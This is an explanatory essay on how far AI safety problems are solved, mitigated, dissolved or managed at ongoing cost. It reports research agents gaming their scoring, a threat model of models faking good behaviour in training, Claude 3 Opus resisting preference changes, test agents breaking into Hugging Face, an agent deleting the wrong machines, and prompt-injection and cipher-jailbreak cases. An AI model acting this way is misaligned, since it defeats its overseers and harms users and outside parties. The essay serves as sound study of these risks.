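A further experiment tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the scores are weak evidence about failures outside it.

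### Whether a mitigated failure is a solved one

All ten failures count as mitigated rather than solved, because the August study does not show that any of the fixes would hold under deliberate attack or in later models, as a solution must. The auditing model invented its own attacks, which is a harder test than a fixed list, but the conversations lasted at most five turns, and an expert attacker can spend hours on a single model. The study also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how developers now train their models.

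The fixes also depended heavily on the choice of tests. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and on a third the model did worse than before training (−11.9%). In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, some methods scored well by refusing harmless requests too. A fix was more likely to generalise when people had already built several good tests of the same failure. New or rare failures may have no tests, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise.

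The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

### Overseeing systems smarter than people

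Leike describes current alignment work as "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once people no longer can, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, and made little progress.

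Hubinger agrees with the optimists that current models are pretty well aligned, and he expects developers to cope with any failure they can easily detect and measure. But correcting a failure requires someone who can tell that the behaviour was bad, and nobody can reliably do that with a system smarter than its overseers. The misaligned models found so far have been easy cases, since they state their bad intentions in their written reasoning and misbehave in made-up scenarios.

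Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards a model for gaining resources and influence, so it may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep its goals from being changed. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct those goals, because the agent's results would already look good. When Hubinger wrote, developers had done little training of this kind, so their record of fixing other failures was weak evidence that they could fix this one.

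Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees that the hard part is still to come. He told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He also said basic methods for using AI to help oversee AI had worked better than he expected.

Optimists answer that alignment can proceed one generation of models at a time. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help supervise the next, slightly more capable one. Leike argues that people need only build a model they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research. They could still check its work, and it could then take on the harder problem.

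Hubinger supports this plan but thinks people would still have to do much of the work. They would have to align the automated researcher first, and a race between companies might leave that researcher too little time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that models that share training data may make the same mistakes, so using one to check another helps less than a second human opinion would. The August study largely avoided these problems by choosing failures that already had benchmarks.

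An earlier experiment came closer to the hard problem of supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker model, which stood in for people. The agents outperformed human researchers. But experiments of this kind use questions whose answers researchers already know, so they can check whether the supervision worked. Researchers wouldn't have those answers when supervising a system that knew more than they did.

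## The view that new kinds of system make old problems irrelevant

Developers can get rid of a failure without fixing it if they stop building the systems that had it. Some people think this has already happened with how to specify human values, one of the problems that most worried safety researchers in the 2010s.

### Why human values looked impossible to specify

An agent that learns from reward alone gets no other information about what people want, and somebody has to define that reward. In the example imagined by Amodei and colleagues, the designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such mistake in advance.

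Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point with a story about a genie. Someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws the mother out. Wishing for her to survive as well would still allow her to be horribly burned. Each correction reveals another concern, and Yudkowsky concluded that no short formula, such as "maximise happiness", captures everything the person cares about. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

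In 2019, three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values, according to Transformer.

A machine may still be able to learn values that are difficult to write down. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* points out that machine learning has already produced systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can specify either skill precisely. MIRI's researchers accepted part of this. Their 2017 research agenda observed that programs can learn to identify cats from examples, and proposed that agents learn human values in a similar way. But it was unclear what the examples would be, or whether an agent that had learned people's values would act on them.

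### What pretraining on human text changed

Language models pick up examples of human values almost by accident. Before developers train a model to be an assistant, they train it to predict the next word across a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. To predict how people react to a broken promise, the model has to learn something about promises. Roger Dearnaley, who has followed AI safety since 2009, argued in 2026 that this makes the old problem of specifying human values trivial. He guesses that a passable description of those values would fill about a gigabyte, which is far too much to write by hand but small enough for a model that runs on a phone.

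Pretraining also changed when models learn human concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that current models have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development. Developers can then refer to those concepts when they train the models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of written principles, would be useless to a system that did not know what "harmless" meant.

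### Barnett's argument and MIRI's reply

In 2023, GPT-4's good sense led some people to ask whether MIRI had been too pessimistic. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, gave a careful version of the case that it had. He distinguished three things:

- **Understanding values.** The AI can work out what people value, but it might lie about this or stay silent.
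- **Specifying values.** People have a function they can consult, which takes any outcome and returns how good it is.
- **Caring about values.** The AI actually tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett argued that specifying human values had become easier, because people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models to be good enough to serve as the function for judging outcomes that researchers had once thought they would struggle to write. He agreed that MIRI had never expected an AI's understanding of human values to be the obstacle, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

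Barnett also argued that MIRI had considered specification hard. On an old web page, MIRI suggested that a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value "probably solves the whole problem". In a 2017 talk, Soares treated choosing the objective and getting the machine to pursue it as separate tasks, both critical. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once did.

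Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting an AI to prefer what humans value, and that knowing those values was not enough. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because it made this harder. If they could be written in one line, training might instil them by luck, but a long and detailed target leaves many ways to miss. He compared AI's progress in understanding human values to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help but are not the main difficulty.

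Barnett accepted another participant's summary of his answer, which was that the target no longer has to be long because a short piece of code can "ask GPT what's good". A critic objected that a short piece of code can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, yet nobody thinks this makes alignment much easier. The comparison seems right about motivation, since neither piece of code makes an AI want to follow the advice. It is less convincing about specification, because a language model can easily score millions of actions during training, which a stranger on the phone cannot do.

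The record of MIRI's beliefs partly supports both sides. Soares could cite the summary of his own paper on value learning, where he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", which is clearly a concern about motivation. But the *Fantasia* broom floods the room because its instructions are incomplete, and GPT-4 would be unlikely to make that mistake. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such skill with language so early.

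### Whether a language model cares

Yudkowsky's reply depends on a distinction that is difficult to test. In the discussion under Roko's post *The dissolution of AI safety*, one participant argued that a model whose output consistently reflects human values "really cares", in the only way a text generator can. Another compared a man who obeys every law but cannot explain any of them with a man who studies the law to get away with crimes. The second man is less trustworthy, even though he understands the law better.

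A model with a preference of its own and a model playing a character with that preference could look the same in every ordinary conversation. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a model may normally play a character that dislikes giving out nerve gas recipes, and that a successful jailbreak may make it play a different one. The supplement's guess is that this is closer to the truth than a real change in what the model wants. It also expresses doubt that models in mid-2025 had preferences in any clear sense, and acknowledges that nobody can read a model's mind to find out.

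A more useful question may be whether a model's good behaviour is robust. One commenter on Barnett's post granted that language models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether a powerful AI would care about other things too, whether its values would carry over to new situations, and whether they would persist when the AI pursued its goals much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters on their input or output. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so by that measure the problem is still open.

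A good specification can also fail when a system optimises for it harder. Suppose a language model judges plans and approves one in every 10,000 harmful plans. A person who asks it about a few plans will probably never notice the error. An agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the judge approves, and if some of those earn especially high scores, the agent will choose them. Barnett conceded that a specification only as good as human judgement might have strange flaws when an AI optimises for it to an extreme. So his argument is strongest for systems that are not much more capable than people.

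### Other concerns that may not apply to language models

Dearnaley's 2026 survey starts from a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in mid-2022, about five months before ChatGPT was released. Dearnaley thinks that most of the list still applies but that several items were based on a kind of AI that developers no longer build.

One such item was that an AI might think in concepts that people do not share. In the standard example, a programmer wants an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in a box, but the AI has no concept that matches "diamond" or "box". Dearnaley answers that language models learn human concepts from human text, so a programmer can tell them what to do. This answer is convincing for a chat assistant but weaker for a larger system that uses a language model as one component. As a commenter on *The dissolution of AI safety* pointed out, a planning program might exchange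 internal signals rather than words with the language model. Reinforcement learning could then teach the planner to use the model's knowledge of the world while avoiding its moral judgement.

Researchers also feared that an AI would keep whatever goal it first acquired and resist correction. Dearnaley thinks language models have nearly the opposite flaw. They can play almost any character, and a prompt is often enough to change which one, so he sees the difficulty as keeping them in one. But in a 2024 experiment Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, so the old worry has not gone away entirely. Dearnaley also acknowledges that this flexibility makes jailbreaks possible. Even if rigid goals were no longer a problem, jailbreaks would have replaced them, leaving the number of open problems unchanged.

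A third concern was that an agent choosing the plan with the highest predicted value will tend to choose one whose value it has overestimated. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Dearnaley proposes a standard statistical correction, in which the agent subtracts a multiple of its own uncertainty:

adjusted value = predicted value − 5 × standard deviation

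Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted value of 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and an unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of 150 with a standard deviation of 20. If the agent subtracts five standard deviations from each, the adjusted values are 90 and 50, so it chooses the familiar plan. Dearnaley argues that any agent unable to be cautious in this way would also be bad at science, and therefore not very dangerous. However, the correction works only if the agent knows how uncertain it is. An agent that is confidently wrong about the unfamiliar plan might give it a standard deviation of 5, which would raise its adjusted value to 125, and the agent would choose it. Even a perfect correction would solve the problem rather than make it irrelevant, because an agent without the correction would still make the error.

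Dearnaley himself says that learned reward functions have largely replaced hand-written ones, but that reward hacking has only changed form. He also agrees with Yudkowsky on the central point, that the danger of extinction comes from an AI not caring about people rather than failing to understand them.

### A test for dissolution

A problem has dissolved if the failure disappeared before developers adopted any method designed to prevent it, and would return if they went back to the old design. In that case, the change of design removed the failure, and researchers did not solve or mitigate it. If developers adopted such a method first, the method may have removed the failure instead. If the failure would not return even under the old design, people have learned something that applies to both designs, which is closer to a solution.

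The evidence that new kinds of system have made value specification irrelevant is mixed. Companies adopted pretraining to make models more capable, and GPT-3 had already changed some observers' minds about the problem. But GPT-4 did what its users meant partly because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop. A new AlphaGo Zero would contain as little information about human values as the first, but its developers could now have a language model score its behaviour, as Anthropic does when it trains Claude on written principles. They could not have done that in 2016. Because a language model's information about human values can be used to train other kinds of system, this part of the problem is closer to being solved than to being irrelevant, at least up to the standard of ordinary human judgement.

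In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered several ways to stop an agent from causing side effects, and described difficulties with most of them. One way was to compare the effects of the agent's plan with what would happen if it did nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous if the agent is a robot holding a heavy box. Another was to penalise influence, measured by how precisely the agent can control its environment. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because it has two settings. The penalty could also lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

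Language models made some of this work unnecessary, because a model trained on text about homes and offices does not need a list of things people want to keep intact. But models still destroy such things, as when GPT-5.6 Sol ran a cleanup on the wrong virtual machines. A model may have learned that people dislike losing data and still delete it, because it guesses wrongly about what is safe to delete or gives too much weight to finishing the task.

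The old design has also partly returned, because developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, it leaves out everything else the user cares about, much as the 2016 robot's reward left out the vase. Pretraining gives the model a better starting point than that robot had, but enough training on a narrow reward could weaken this advantage.

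### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a clearer case of a problem that disappears when the kind of system changes, although it usually harms output quality rather than safety. It affects generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were once a leading way to generate images. A GAN trains a generator network, which makes images, against a discriminator network, which tries to tell them from real ones. If the generator finds a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator, it may produce only those. For example, a GAN trained on photographs of every breed of dog might generate only poodles.

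In an online discussion about how AI researchers deal with flaws, one participant said the available remedies for mode collapse were hacks that did not completely resolve it. Another replied that the solution was to use a different model, the variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. This model covers the full variety of its training data but produces worse images, so the choice depends on whether the user cares more about variety or quality. The first participant worried that researchers would also respond to a lethal flaw with one hack after another. The second thought hacks were useful for most problems, and that researchers would be more careful if the threat were clear.

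By the test above, switching models dissolved mode collapse without solving it, because the failure went away with no method aimed at it. Anyone who trains a simple GAN today may see it again. Whether the switch counts as a fix depends on what developers give up by switching. Those who needed sharp images and moved to variational autoencoders exchanged mode collapse for blurriness. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, later offered both quality and variety, so most developers no longer had a reason to accept the risk of mode collapse.

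Researchers also use the term "mode collapse" for chat assistants, whose answers become less varied after training on human feedback. The cause is different from that in GANs, since raters reward typical, agreeable answers and there is no discriminator. A remedy for GANs would not fix it, so it is better to count it as a new problem. Dearnaley sees a safety benefit in the reduced variety, because a model that sticks to typical behaviour is less likely to do something strange and harmful.

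### Safe exploration and the incidents of 2026

Safe exploration is the problem of preventing an agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. Such an agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some mistakes are irreversible. Amodei and colleagues noted that some of the safety problems they described make sense only for reinforcement learning, and safe exploration is the most obvious example. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero avoided the danger by practising in simulation, where losing a game harms nobody.

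A language model does not explore during pretraining, because it learns from fixed text. Its mistakes are wrong guesses about the next word. Developers needed no safety method to prevent harm from those guesses, and the danger would return if models learned by acting in the real world. For pretraining, safe exploration therefore passes both parts of the test.

That result holds only while models learn mainly from text. A commenter on *The dissolution of AI safety* doubted that developers would settle for systems that only give advice, since a single prompt, run repeatedly, can turn a language model into an agent. He expected such agents to bring back most of the classical concerns about badly specified goals. Training them also makes safe exploration relevant again, because they learn partly by running code and using tools. Developers can confine them to isolated environments, but any flaws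 in the isolation weaken the protection.

The incidents of 2026 in which agents reached real outside systems put that isolation in doubt. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, an outside company suffered the consequences of a test before OpenAI had decided that the agents were safe to release. This is close to the danger the 2016 paper described.

The two failures differ somewhat, however. A robot that puts a wet mop in a socket is experimenting without knowing what will happen, while agents that break into a company's systems are carrying out a plan. A test also normally measures what a model has already learned without teaching it anything new. Depending on why the agents did it, the break-in might fit better under reward hacking or side effects. A break-in during reinforcement learning would match the 2016 definition much more closely. It would also be more worrying, because if it led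 to a higher score, training would make the agent more likely to try it again.

If safe exploration covers any harm that an AI system does outside the laboratory before its release, then the problem has returned and belongs among the open problems again. Under the narrower 2016 definition, the Hugging Face break-in shows that the conditions for the problem have returned, but it is not a clear example of the problem.

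## The view that problems are managed at a continuing cost

People who hold the fourth view ask how much it costs to keep a safety problem at a tolerable level, and whether that cost grows as AI systems become more capable. They think that whether the problem is solved is usually the wrong question. Banks, for example, have never solved fraud, but they spend money every year to keep it low enough to stay in business.

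### Safety tax functions

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to think about this cost in *Safety tax functions* (2024). Some people describe alignment as a problem that can be solved, after which developers could stop investing in it. Others describe a safety tax, meaning spending on safety as a share of spending on capability, which suggests that developers will have to keep paying. Cotton-Barratt treats both as special cases of one function, which gives the level of safety S needed to avert the danger from a technology at capability level C. The key question is how S changes as C rises.

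S levels off after someone solves a once-and-done problem. For example, builders can keep using fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than anyone first had in mind. If the problem is ongoing, S keeps rising. Computer security is the standard example, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways to break in.

Most problems are probably partly solved and partly managed through ongoing work or overhead. Error-correcting codes protect messages from noise, but they make communication slightly less efficient for as long as they are used. Individual security holes can often be fixed completely, though new ones keep appearing.

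Cotton-Barratt measures S and C by the total invested in each so far, in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is then S divided by C. This measure is rough because it combines the cost of research with the cost of applying the results.

Safety is also a matter of degree, so he imagines a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. If they understand a problem well, the curves are close together, because greater safety mostly means adding backups. For AI the curves may be far apart. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a tax that looks generous on one estimate could be far too low on another.

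### A worked example

Suppose problem A has a one-time cost of 10 units, while problem B costs a developer 2% of its capability spending for as long as it builds AI systems.

| Capability spending | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 2 (2%) | 12 (12%) |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 200 (2%) | 210 (2.1%) |

At first A costs five times as much as B. The two cost the same when capability spending reaches 500, and by 10,000 B costs 20 times as much as A. In the mixed case, shown in the last column, the combined tax falls quickly and then flattens out just above 2%, because by then almost all of it pays for B.

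A count of open problems would miss most of this, because it would show A as solved and B as open whether B required 2 units of resources or 200.

The example also shows how this view could combine with the view that problems accumulate. If each new paradigm added one problem like B, five paradigms would bring the tax to 10%, and growth alone would never reduce it. If each paradigm added only problems like A, a developer whose budget grew tenfold each time would hardly notice them. Research can also lower the cost of ongoing problems. If someone found a way to manage B for 0.1% of capability spending, its cost when that spending is 10,000 would fall from 200 to 10, the same as A's.

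### Where the tax might peak

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm. It would then rise to a peak and settle at a lower level once little is left to discover about making the technology safe. The height of the peak probably matters most. Companies and governments could fairly easily agree to a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden or long peak would also make agreement harder.

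There could be several peaks as the technology passes through different stages. Cotton-Barratt also notes that a paradigm change might make earlier investments less relevant, a possibility his simple curves leave out.

In a follow-up four days later, Cotton-Barratt considered risks to humanity's survival and argued that the required tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He reasoned that systems about as capable as people would struggle to gain independent power, because AI companies would be watching for this and would still control the hardware. By the time systems are far more capable than people, earlier ones will probably have worked out much of the theory needed to align them. In between, AI might automate capability research much faster than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure.

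The point about measurement has some support, since the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested also depended on good tests. The rest of the argument is a guess about systems that do not exist yet, and Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in it. He also concedes that new paradigms could make established safety practices obsolete, and the tax might then rise again when he expects it to fall.

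### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that much of the work of managing AI's risks should be done outside AI companies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and under human control. They think nobody can build a model that is impossible to misuse, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

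Their example is phishing. A criminal might use AI to search social media for a company's employees, choose targets, and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and a model that writes the email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud. More information about the user could help, but giving the model access to private data would create a new security risk.

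Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at the points where attackers try to use what the AI has produced. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. For bioweapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for dangerous materials. They still see some value in training models to refuse, which has reduced harmful and biased output and slows casual attackers.

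Because some attacks and accidents will get through, they also emphasise resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misaligned AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

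The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deployment, where organisations can require a system to behave well in minor tasks before giving it major ones. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in, so no customer had a chance to reject them. The incident still supports the advice to strengthen outside systems, since better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents.

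The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but was more worried about safety. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers do not foresee, which justifies extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They pointed out that when computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report bugs, built safer operating systems and got better at distributing fixes. Automated tools have also been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and although anyone can download them, they came to be used mainly for defense.

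They concede that the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also concede that governments have done too little to build resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

Downstream defences also make the safety tax harder to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies. But others have to pay for it, and a hospital's spending on better security does not appear in a developer's safety budget. A developer's safety tax could therefore fall while the total cost to society rose.

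### Rapid response to jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied a way to manage jailbreaks instead of trying to stop them all. New defences had rarely lasted, and attackers had publicly broken even some of the best within hours of their release. The researchers therefore tested how well a developer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples.

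They used six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by a separate model that screened incoming prompts. The experiment had four steps:

1. The defence received a few successful attacks of each type.
2. Another language model wrote many similar attacks, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The researchers called this step jailbreak proliferation.
3. The defence adapted to the original and generated attacks, using harmless prompts to avoid blocking too much.
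4. The researchers tested it on new attacks of the same type and on variants it had not seen. For example, one strategy hid requests in a simple letter-shifting cipher or in numerical codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

The best of the five defences they compared retrained the screening model. After a single example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks using those strategies more than 240-fold, and that of the variants more than 15-fold, while refusing only slightly more harmless prompts. Without proliferation, about 12% of attacks across the two sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the defence had the full set of generated examples.

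These are large reductions, but the researchers had chosen the variants in advance. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker could study the defence and design an attack to defeat it. They also assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. The defence cannot adapt to an attack that nobody has noticed, and noticing it may be the hardest part in practice.

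### What developers do now

Developers now try to find new attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack the agent. This model drafts a prompt injection, tests it in a simulation, and revises it based on the agent's response. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot access.

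OpenAI discovered an attack in which a malicious email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist such attacks and improves the safeguards around it.

OpenAI gives no figures for how much the loop reduces successful attacks. It expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will never be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*.

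The cost of managing a problem can nevertheless fall quickly. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of users' traffic. The new version checks every conversation with a method that needs little computation because it uses the model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. It refuses 0.05% of traffic.

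An intermediate design cost about 50% more to run than the older approach, and the new system costs less than a fortieth as much as that design. If those ratios apply to the original 23%, the extra cost is now around 1%. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives a higher figure, close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. On either figure, the safety tax for this problem has fallen sharply. But the problem is only mitigated. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked.

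Developers might also save money by concentrating expensive safeguards on the most dangerous actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* calculates that spending 100 times the usual amount on 0.1% of actions would add only about 10% to the total cost. Someone would have to know which actions are dangerous. The post suggests designing work so that few actions are dangerous, as companies do when they give only a few employees direct access to the bank account. That seems feasible for a major database migration, but the cleanup in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the wrong virtual machines might have looked too routine for special treatment.

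### Failures that come too fast or do too much harm

The main objection to this view is that people can manage a problem only if they notice failures in time and survive them. The argument from repeated deployment depends on the same conditions. A simple formula shows why speed may not be enough:

harm before the fix = harmful uses per day × days until the fix × average harm per use

If attackers use a new jailbreak 20 times a day and the developer blocks it after five days, they will have used it 100 times. The harm is trivial if each use produces an insult, but a quick fix does little good if just one use gives a terrorist the missing step in making a contagious pathogen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage.

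Dario Amodei thinks biology is the most worrying case. A pathogen spreads by itself, but people have to organise testing, vaccines and treatment, so much of the damage would probably happen before they could respond. He therefore wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders may be able to keep up.

One reply is that even a catastrophic attack takes time to prepare. Anthropic expects the attackers it is guarding against to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It uses fast classifiers to block dangerous conversations as they happen and more powerful ones to look for jailbreaks afterwards, so it should have many chances to catch an attacker. However, this is a forecast, and a more capable model might give attackers what they need in fewer answers.

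Another reply is that information is not enough to make a weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to obtain. Amodei agrees that companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA, but he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu. He sees screening as an addition to safeguards on AI models, not a replacement. His evidence suggests that downstream defences could be much better, but that relying on them before they improve would be dangerous.

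Misaligned AI is harder to manage because a system might hide its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and use several layers of defence in case one fails. They acknowledge that their optimism could be wrong, for example if an agent escaped from an obscure company and copied itself. OpenAI had full access to its models, yet was slow to catch the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

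## Toxic output and hallucination compared

People who think AI safety is improving often cite toxic output, while those who disagree often cite hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. In 2022 OpenAI tried to reduce both with the same training method, and hallucination fell more. Since then, unprompted abuse has become very rare in leading chatbots, but false statements are still common on hard questions.

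### Toxicity before chat assistants

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, cut each in half, and gave the first halves to language models as prompts to continue. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the main measure was how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

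Given 25 attempts at each prompt, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, the 50% figure would imply a toxic continuation in about 2.7% of attempts. That would still be too high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for applications.

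The remedies available in 2020 helped only somewhat. Banning a list of offensive words lowered GPT-2's toxicity rate on harmless prompts from 48% to 43%, and further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. Using a toxicity classifier to steer the model during generation also worked well, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried a broader approach at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers the contractors would prefer. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request, it was no less toxic than GPT-3. The training had mainly taught the model to follow instructions, so when the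 researchers asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

The same training cut hallucination from 41% of cases with GPT-3 to 21% with InstructGPT on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Given those results, it was reasonable in 2022 to expect hallucination to disappear before toxic output.

### Unprompted and requested abuse

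A year later, *DecodingTrust* (2023) repeated the harmless prompts on newer GPT models. Only about 1% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 50% for GPT-3. The comparison is rough because Perspective API, the scoring tool, can change between versions, which makes old scores hard to reproduce (*TriEval*, 2026). But such a change is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

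More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally gave non-toxic replies to non-toxic inputs. OpenAI's very low harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol covers everyday traffic, including users who were trying to get the model to produce abuse. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports that OpenAI's older tests for disallowed content had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. OpenAI replaced them with tests built around cases that its models still handled badly, so failure rates on the new tests are much higher than in ordinary use.

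Toxic output that somebody provokes or asks for has proved more persistent. In the same 2026 study of toxicity, every model was highly likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic output. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four small open models, all trained to follow instructions, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtler hostile content that obvious filters tend to miss. The models gave toxic responses between 34% and 40% of the time. They have 3 to 8 billion parameters and are older than the current leading assistants, so the figures show what freely available models can still produce rather than how the best products behave. The company that runs a chatbot can also cause the problem, as xAI did in July 2025 when Grok posted antisemitic messages after a change to its instructions.

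The fall in unprompted abuse could be due to filters in the finished product, changes in how people use the models, or research on training. Training probably explains most of the fall on the 2020 test. *DecodingTrust* kept the old prompts, so a change in what customers type cannot account for its result. The 2026 study of toxicity also found that fine-tuned models produced fewer toxic outputs. InstructGPT's 25% improvement was far too small to account for the whole fall, so later training must have done more, perhaps along with filters.

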